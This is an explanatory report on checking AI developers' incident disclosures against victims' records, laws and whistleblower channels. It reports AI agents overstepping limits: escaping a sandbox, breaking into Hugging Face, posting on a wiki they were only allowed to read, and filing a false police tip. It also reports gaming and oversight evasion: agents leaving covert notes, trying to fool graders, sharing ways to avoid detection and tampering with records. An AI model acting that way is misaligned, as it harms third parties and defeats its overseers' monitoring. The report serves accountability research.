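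Before relying on any incident report, it is worth searching for later reports on the same event, because the company may have published corrections elsewhere. The July page has one marked update, from August 3, which fixes the name of an evaluation in the passage about OpenAI. Anthropic withdrew its main explanation in a separate post, so somebody who reads only the July page won't learn that the explanation was withdrawn.

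### The false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic published a set of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data behind a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

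One of those forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a suspect.

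It is unclear which rule the model broke. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. By the company's own account, the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. A false witness statement in a murder case is arguably destructive, in which case the model broke the last rule. Otherwise, the instructions did not cover what it did, and it is harder to blame the model than whoever sent it to random live websites with those instructions.

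The dates show how long each step took. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the discovery date for the tip, and the other dates come from Anthropic and the police.

| Event | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three break-ins | From April | July 24 | July 27, though it had not reached one of them by July 30 | July 30 |
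| Fourth break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in detection, which a faster disclosure procedure would not have shortened. The nine days are harder to excuse, because in July, within three days of finding the incidents, Anthropic had contacted the organizations it had broken into, and telling a police department that one tip is false takes very little investigation.

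It is also unclear why the search of 481 million transcripts did not find the tip, since Anthropic described that search nearly three weeks before it found the tip. The search may not have included the relevant logs, or it may have included them but a false statement on a web form was not considered as severe as a break-in. Anthropic's wording in September is consistent with either explanation.

The police confirmed part of the story. They didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. This supports Anthropic's claim that the case had minimal real-world impact, but it was a spam filter that kept the tip from detectives, and nothing at Anthropic would have stopped them from spending time on it.

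Anthropic left the organizations in the October report unnamed, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked not to be named. Those are sound reasons, and the organizations can always identify themselves. The Philadelphia police did so the same week, telling reporters when Anthropic had notified them and when it planned to publish, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

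The evidence is thinner for cases where nobody has come forward. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, some in May and some in August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. If the August date is right, some were sent after Anthropic had begun tightening its cybersecurity tests, which would suggest that the first repairs were too narrow. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

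### Departures from the safety framework

All these cases concern what models did, but Anthropic has also disclosed times when it fell short of its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic made its first, small admissions in October 2024, when it announced the second version of the policy. It said that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its placeholder tests. It also thought that standard prompting techniques might have slightly improved its models' performance in some evaluations. This fault is more serious than it sounds, because these evaluations are meant to find the most a model can do. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

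Such admissions do a company very little harm, and a company hiding something much worse could make them too. Anthropic's disclosure about its missing bioweapon filters is better evidence of candour.

Under the 2024 version of the policy, staff could anonymously report suspected non-compliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy and was to keep the board informed of substantial cases. The public had no equivalent right to hear about them. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months under the policy, as well as separate reports on model behaviour, so it at least has a regular place where it could disclose departures from the policy.

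California's SB 53 adds little here because an evaluation that finishes late is not a critical safety incident, so the developer need not report it. An outsider should therefore check whether each risk report plainly states how the company departed from its framework, or that it did not. If the report says neither, the outsider should ask the company for such a statement. A developer risks little legally by staying silent about a minor departure, but a materially false denial could bring a penalty.

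Changes to risk reports are also worth reading. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* on the model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and revised it three days later. According to the report's list of changes, the company clarified that its red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to defeat the monitoring system, had covered one key component and not the full system. It also narrowed a statement about risk to alignment failures similar to those it had already seen in that model. Both edits weakened Anthropic's claims, so anyone who had quoted the first version was now overstating the evidence.

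### Whether disclosure predicts real policing

Pollution control offers some of the best evidence on whether companies that report their own violations also police themselves well. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied US companies that had reported their own violations under the Audit Policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency reduces or waives certain penalties for companies that discover a violation themselves, report it promptly and correct it. Since 2000, "promptly" has meant within 21 days of discovery.

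Toffel and Short tracked facilities that had disclosed violations and compared them with similar facilities that had not. The disclosing facilities improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had shifted inspections away from these facilities, treating disclosure as a sign that a company was policing itself. The results suggest that this shift was mostly justified.

This is mildly encouraging about a developer like Anthropic, which has published a lot that it could have withheld. But there are several reasons not to rely on it heavily.

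The researchers could measure compliance because the EPA and state agencies inspected facilities whether or not the facilities had reported violations themselves. Nobody routinely inspects AI developers, so there is no independent record to test whether those that disclose more also behave better. Even with such records, researchers would have little to compare, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of regulated facilities.

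Companies using the Audit Policy reported breaches of law, many of them paperwork failures, to an agency that could punish them. But Anthropic mostly reports to the public, about conduct that is often legal, and decides for itself what is serious enough to include. In September it promised clear criteria for what it reports and when, which would help outsiders interpret a quarter with few or no reported incidents.

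The facilities also did not choose at random whether to disclose. Their managers may have already decided to clean up, and disclosed as a result. If so, disclosure would still help an outsider predict behaviour, but a lawmaker could not assume that forcing reluctant companies to disclose would make them improve too.

An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations voluntarily if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. Anthropic's July review loosely fits this pattern of disclosure prompted partly by outside pressure. The review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the missing transcripts turned up because METR was about to see them.

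## Comparing the report with legal filings and other people's records

Outsiders can look for what a company left out of its report in the records of people its violation affected, which the company cannot edit. Those people may have logs and emails showing what happened and when the company told them. Traces can also remain on public websites, and regulators may hold filings. The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the best case to practise on because both Hugging Face and OpenAI published detailed accounts.

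### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI kept them in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no open route to the internet. It had switched off the filters that stop its released products from helping with cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

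Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 26 that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. The agents had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal software service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. On July 8, some of the agents used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass, and gathered login credentials that other people had left exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator access to some of them and copied four private code repositories.

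Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

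On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that this was how OpenAI realized its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI (2026) admitted this publicly on July 21.

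### The two companies' accounts side by side

Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on July 27. Its summary, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face recovered many of the details from logs the agents had left on an outside machine they were using as a base. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post on July 28 and published its full report a month later.

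| Point | Hugging Face, July 16 and 27 | OpenAI, July 21 to 29 | OpenAI, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face's own detection system | OpenAI's security team, "internally" | An OpenAI alert six days after the intrusion ended |
| Earlier warnings at OpenAI | Not visible to Hugging Face | None mentioned | Signs in May, on June 27 and on July 5 |
| What the agents reached | Five customer datasets, internal data and credentials | Test solutions in a production database | Also four code repositories and credentials for internal messaging |
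| Other services | An outside machine used as a base | Four accounts on four services | More detail on two of the services |
| Models | Unknown on July 16 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | The same two, with the unreleased model doing most of it |

Anyone can check whether the dates fit together. OpenAI's first entry for internal data obtained from Hugging Face's systems is at 04:38 UTC on July 11. The last action Hugging Face recovered is at 14:14 UTC on July 13, about 2.4 days later. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, which draws on Hugging Face's reconstruction, gives about two and a half days.

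The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction and could read it before finishing its own. The much shorter July 16 disclosure is better evidence. Hugging Face wrote it before either company knew that OpenAI was involved, so it could not have changed its account to suit OpenAI. By July 28, OpenAI had given Hugging Face special access to its cybersecurity tools, and OpenAI's announcement included a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. Nothing suggests that this led Hugging Face to misrepresent the facts. But when a victim has published several accounts, an outsider should start with whatever it wrote before the AI developer contacted it.

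Victims also have reasons to play down an incident. Hugging Face needed to reassure customers, and on July 16 it described unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. OpenAI's August report makes the intrusion sound considerably worse, though Hugging Face may not have known the full extent then. Hugging Face also had to correct its July 27 account. Two days later, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), it clarified that the agents had not compromised Modal, the cloud company that hosted the outside machine, but had got in through a program that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured.

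OpenAI's July account had a more serious gap. OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true of the alert on July 19. But the August report shows that staff had noticed related activity three times before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
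- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked the shared service offline, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaws and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

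OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. That seems to understate what happened on June 27, when responders knew which test was causing the trouble and let it continue. OpenAI therefore had to do more than improve its alerts, because better alerts do little good if the person who receives one lets the run continue. It has since told staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which addresses the problem if staff follow the instruction.

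Hugging Face could not have found any of this in its logs. A victim's records can confirm what the models did to it, but they rarely show whether the developer ignored earlier warnings.

Some of OpenAI's July wording was accurate but easy to misread. On July 28, it wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part, but the statement did not cover it because OpenAI had already released that model earlier in the month.

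The August report still has gaps. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI also included no extracts from its logs, did not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue, and left a review of how it responds to such incidents for later. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to the test, but METR and Redwood Research, who traced about 700 agents to the attack, concluded that most were trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

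### Using other people's questions as a checklist

Outsiders can find more gaps by listing other people's allegations and checking whether the company confirmed, denied or ignored each one. A letter of August 3 from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general is a good place to start. Drawing on press reports, they wrote that an agent had left notes apparently meant for future versions of itself, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI's August report confirms that agents left notes for one another, though it quotes only one real note. It does not address the claim about disconnected monitoring. A customer or journalist could reasonably ask OpenAI about that claim directly, though the company's silence does not prove it true.

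The attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including internal complaints about safeguards, and warned that a court could penalize it for not doing so. This was sensible because cleaning up after a break-in can destroy evidence. According to Willison's account of OpenAI's talk at a security conference, the company deleted the agents' messages after the outage in early July. OpenAI wrote in its August report that it had preserved the storage of the compromised service. Both can be true if OpenAI kept a copy before clearing the live system, but only someone with the power to demand that copy can check.

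### Traces on public websites

OpenAI's August report covers May in some detail, including agents that reached the internet and wrote files to Hugging Face. It doesn't mention a German website that OpenAI agents had taken over that spring. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter revealed the case on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They wrote that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks.

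The site was DseWiki, a 25-year-old wiki about programming. OpenAI had given the agents permission only to read it. According to Euronews (2026), they made more than 18,000 posts there, sharing answers and ways to avoid human detection. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

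On July 28, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity of comparable "severity or scale". That may well be accurate, since spamming a wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers, but it left readers with the impression that nothing else of note had happened. OpenAI could say that the defaced wiki was not relevant to its August report, which was about Hugging Face, but the July statement makes that argument less convincing.

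The researchers did not need a subpoena or OpenAI's cooperation. Within days, they and others had found traces on more sites (Fortune, 2026). But a post on a public website does not prove whose agent wrote it. Fortune described the agents as "seemingly" OpenAI's, and it is hard to be more definite without the company's logs. Public pages also change, so anyone who finds such traces should save dated copies before asking the company about them.

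### What the law makes developers report

Most of this information came out because somebody chose to publish it. The public would have learned very little from the main laws on incident reporting, as the table shows. The deadlines come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
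|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Certain deaths or injuries, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Much the same as California | Deaths, serious cybersecurity breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
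| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Made public | An anonymized yearly summary, from January 2027 | A yearly report by the office | Nothing automatically |
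| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most of the violations in the public record therefore fall outside the duty to report, almost certainly including xAI's altered Grok prompt, Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters and its model's false police tip. Some of these might still breach a developer's safety framework, which is punishable under SB 53, but the developer would not have to report them to the state as incidents.

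The EU's code of practice sets out one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The code covers far more events than California's law does, and the possible fine is much larger. A fine of 3% of yearly turnover would be $900 million for a company with $30 billion in turnover, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

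The contents of the reports differ just as much. Under SB 53, the developer gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Under the EU code, the developer also has to explain the root cause and the chain of events, and list what it has corrected or recommends correcting. While the incident remains unresolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An official in Brussels could therefore learn from the file whether the company had enforced its rules, while an official in Sacramento would have to ask the company.

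### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. His reading of the law is probably right, but the issue is less clear-cut than it first appears.

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's provision on deception could apply. The law excludes deception only in tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer. OpenAI had designed ExploitGym to measure hacking, and the agents' attempts at deception were unintended. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI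 was running.

In its August report, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records of their work to hide cheating from the automated grader. This looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI's best reply is that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately rely on. The deception would also have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, a vague test that no court appears to have interpreted.

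Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published those details. In September, a spokesperson for the office still defended the narrow reading, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for strengthening SB 53.

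The EU code probably covers the attack, since it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI became aware of the breach on July 20, the deadline was July 25. OpenAI might argue that the code doesn't apply because the model mostly responsible was a prototype that nobody in Europe could use, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report, though KQED reported that a company spokesperson said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident.

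California's Office of Emergency Services may hold another useful record. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The warnings in May and on June 27 both concerned models running inside OpenAI, and both fell in the second quarter of 2026. If OpenAI filed a summary for that quarter, the office could compare it with what OpenAI admitted in August. But the law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the office to limit access to reports on internal use to people with a specific need to know, so nobody else is likely to see the comparison.

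### What anyone has filed or enforced

Outsiders do not know whether any developer has filed a critical incident report in California. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the Attorney General and the emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. Neither office has to publish the reports. The first yearly summary may cover very few incidents, or none.

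No penalty under SB 53 or fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to have become public by early December 2026. In September, members of the European Parliament called on the AI Office to act urgently over the German wiki, Euronews reported.

Prosecutors with older and broader laws have moved faster. Alabama issued a subpoena to OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California followed with a subpoena and a lawsuit. In the suit, filed on November 16, California blames the break-in on OpenAI's lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and faults its monitoring (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Accusing OpenAI of failing to file a report would have been awkward, because the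 state's own emergency office had said none was due.

A complaint contains one side's allegations, and an outsider should not treat it as a finding. It is useful mainly because of the legal process that may follow, in which OpenAI will have to admit or deny specific statements, and the state can ask for internal records and question staff under oath. Such questioning can clarify the June 27 decision to let the run continue. If the two sides settle early, however, most of the internal records may never become public.

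### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can check for a violation even if it harms no one. The Midas Project's complaint about missing risk ratings was at least its second under SB 53. In February 2026, it had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. That earlier complaint relied almost entirely on documents that OpenAI had published.

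OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

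OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts.

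The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the way it settled the question is troubling. A rule does little to constrain a company that can wait until it releases a product and then say in the release documents that the rule does not apply. If OpenAI had changed the framework, SB 53 would have required it to publish the change and a justification. Clarifying the old wording in a safety report arguably avoids that requirement.

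The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state appears to have issued no finding or penalty by early December. Outsiders cannot tell whether it investigated and rejected the complaint or never opened a case, so they can infer very little from the lack of a penalty about who was right. The Hugging Face attack does not show who was right either, because different models carried it out.

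### Nuclear plants and their public event notices

US nuclear regulation provides an example of company filings that outsiders can read. Operators of nuclear power plants must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, when any of a long list of events occurs. They have one hour after declaring an emergency, and four or eight hours for most other events. The regulator usually posts the notices on its website within a few days, with the plant's name and a description of what happened. For many of the more significant events, the operator must also file a written report on the cause and the corrective action within 60 days, and this is normally public too.

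The list includes events that hurt nobody, such as an unplanned automatic reactor shutdown, and this is probably the system's most important feature. Every plant files notices from time to time, so a single notice is not a scandal, and a plant that files far fewer than similar ones invites questions. California asks AI developers to report only when something has gone badly wrong or come close to it. A developer may therefore go years without filing anything, and outsiders can learn very little from that.

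Public notices about nuclear plants can show that a company punished somebody. Operators must report certain violations of their drug and alcohol rules, including a supervisor's failed test, within 24 hours. The notice typically includes the person's type of job and what happened to their access to the plant, but not their name.

An outsider can use these notices to check whether a plant disclosed an event, how quickly it did so and what it promised to fix. Unlike AI developers, the plants also have resident inspectors from the regulator, so an operator that hides an event runs a real risk of being caught.

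An operator writes the first notice within hours of the event and often gets details wrong. It can also retract a notice if it later decides that the event did not qualify. The regulator withholds sensitive security information. AI developers could fairly claim the same exception for flaws they have not yet fixed, but not for the fact that an incident occurred.

### NASA's confidential reports from pilots

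Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send accounts of mistakes and hazards. The system has received more than two million reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to a public database.

People have a good reason to send NASA these reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, generally will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a violation they reported to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the pilot had no other proven violation in the previous five years. NASA is a suitable recipient because it has no power to punish anyone, and the regulator has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

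As a result, people report candidly on events that no outsider would otherwise hear of, such as a crew misreading a clearance and correcting the mistake seconds later. Researchers can search the database to find out whether a problem exists and how it tends to arise, but not how common it is, because reporting is voluntary and some people are much more likely to report than others. They also cannot check whether a particular airline dealt with a particular violation, because NASA has removed the details they would need.

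Public notices like those in the nuclear industry would therefore be much more helpful to someone checking whether a developer enforced its rules. A confidential system would be better at uncovering events like the one on June 27, when the on-call staff let a run continue and outsiders were unlikely to find out. The staff might well have described that decision to a neutral body if doing so protected them from punishment.

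Reports would be harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and many readers could guess the company from a description of its test set-up. The body that receives the reports might have to delay publishing them for a year or more, or publish only the general lesson.

Outsiders currently cannot read the individual reports submitted under California's system, although they can read nuclear notices. SB 53 also does not offer developers any leniency for reporting, whereas the aviation regulator offers it to pilots.

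## Judging whether employees could safely contradict the company

Employees can contradict a company's account of a violation when no outside record can. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's agents keep running on June 27 knew about that decision two months before the public did. But employees' silence supports the company's account only if some of them knew the facts and could have spoken safely.

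Suppose that a company's account is false, that 20 employees know this, and that each has an independent 10% chance of saying so where an outsider would hear. The chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A reader who was 50% confident in the account should be about 89% confident after hearing no objection. But if fear cuts each employee's chance of speaking to 0.5%, all 20 will keep quiet about 90% of the time, and the reader's confidence should rise only to about 53%. Silence is also weak evidence if staff feel safe but only three of them know the facts, in which case the reader's confidence should rise to about 58%.

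These invented figures assume that staff never dispute a true account, and they ignore the influence colleagues have on one another. But a journalist who has heard nothing from staff can at least ask how many people knew and what they would have risked by speaking.

### What to ask about a reporting channel

Outsiders can rarely ask staff directly whether they feel safe. They can ask the company about the conditions for reporting:

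- Who may report? Contractors and former employees often know the facts, and some depend less on the company's goodwill.
- Who receives the report, and does that person work for anyone it accuses? A company lawyer has a duty to the company, which may conflict with the interests of the person reporting.
- Can staff report anonymously, and can the investigator put follow-up questions to them without learning who they are? Otherwise an investigation may stall for want of one detail.
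- Does the person who reported hear the outcome, and by when?
- What do employment and exit contracts forbid, and what does it cost to break them?
- Has the company published its policy, and figures on how staff use it?

A good written policy does not help if staff have never read it or don't believe it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers. Its *AI Companies*, a call for developers to publish their policies, reports that many interviewees did not know or understand their company's system. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the system. AIWI is campaigning on the issue and does not say how many people it interviewed, so its findings are a reason to worry but do not show how common the problem is.

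A developer could produce better evidence by having an independent party run an anonymous staff survey. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, suggests a benchmark: at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can run a hotline while its contracts discourage people from speaking. OpenAI introduced an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, according to a web notice accompanying its *Raising Concerns Policy*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worried that the company was neglecting safety, resigned the same month. He later wrote that his exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause, which would have stopped him from criticizing OpenAI, and that he stood to lose his vested equity (shares he had already earned) if he did not sign within 60 days. He refused, but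 those who signed had a strong financial reason not to contradict a misleading account from the company.

The terms became public in May 2024. OpenAI apologized, dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it unless it also bound the company. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking developers to let staff warn the public about risks. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they did not yet feel safe.

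In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, citing the Washington Post, reports that they alleged the agreements could have penalized staff who took concerns to federal regulators. They also alleged that staff had to give up their right to whistleblower awards, which the SEC pays for information that leads to large penalties. If so, the agreements obstructed regulators who could have demanded OpenAI's records.

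OpenAI's stated terms are now much better. It published its reporting policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a longer one in January 2026. It told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses may still limit some public disclosures but do not restrict reports inside the company or to regulators. It uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree to one. A regulator who has heard no complaints from OpenAI's staff therefore has slightly more reason than a journalist to think that the staff have none. However, the company's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made people more cautious about talking to anyone.

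Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, and it renounced them in July 2024. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, cites former employees who say that the earlier clauses were explicit and that Anthropic rejected at least one attempt to contest them. Anthropic now promises in its safety framework that no such clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause exists. Without the second promise, outsiders could not tell who has agreed to keep quiet.

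According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her case isn't about AI safety, but anyone at Meta who has signed a non-disparagement agreement now knows that the company may enforce it.

### The five companies' policies

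Only OpenAI has published a general whistleblowing policy, though Anthropic has published one for breaches of its safety framework. The table draws on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and, for the other three developers, the Future of Life Institute's evidence up to June 3, 2026.

| Company | Published policy | Route for reports about senior people | What the person reporting hears |
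|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for misconduct and AI safety | No separate route; the compliance team may inform a board committee | Misconduct: reply in 2 business days, update within 30 days. Safety: notice when the review ends |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | A board member, if the report concerns the officer in charge of the framework | No deadline in the framework |
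| Google DeepMind | No; Google's code of conduct lists channels | A separate route, by Google's account | Few public details |
| Meta | No; its code of conduct has a summary | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| xAI | No | Nothing public | Nothing public |

The Future of Life Institute also scored the policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The gaps between the first three are too small to mean much. Google's score is based largely on its answers to the institute's survey, whereas OpenAI's policy is public.

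Some of the individual scores look wrong. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although it says in its policy that its Integrity Line lets investigators communicate with people who remain anonymous. It got ten for having a separate route for complaints about executives, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the lack of such a route as a gap, and the policy's text supports AIWI. A zero can also mean that the institute simply found no information. It is safer to use the scores to find questions, and then read the policy to answer them.

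OpenAI's policy gives safety concerns a lighter review than misconduct, a weakness that a checklist would probably miss. When the company investigates misconduct, it gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether somebody broke a rule. OpenAI says its review of safety concerns is "not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can close the matter if they are.

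Suppose a colleague had objected on June 27 to letting the ExploitGym run continue. Under this procedure, the compliance team could have closed its review after finding that the on-call staff had the relevant facts and the authority to decide. The colleague would have heard that the review was over, perhaps without anyone judging whether the decision was right. In fairness to OpenAI, many safety disagreements are about judgment, and a company can't hold a disciplinary inquiry into each one.

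The boundary between the two procedures is unclear for breaches of OpenAI's safety framework, the cases that matter most here. OpenAI lists non-compliance with the framework as an example of a safety concern, but counts violations of law and intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so a breach could be both. An outsider should ask which procedure OpenAI used.

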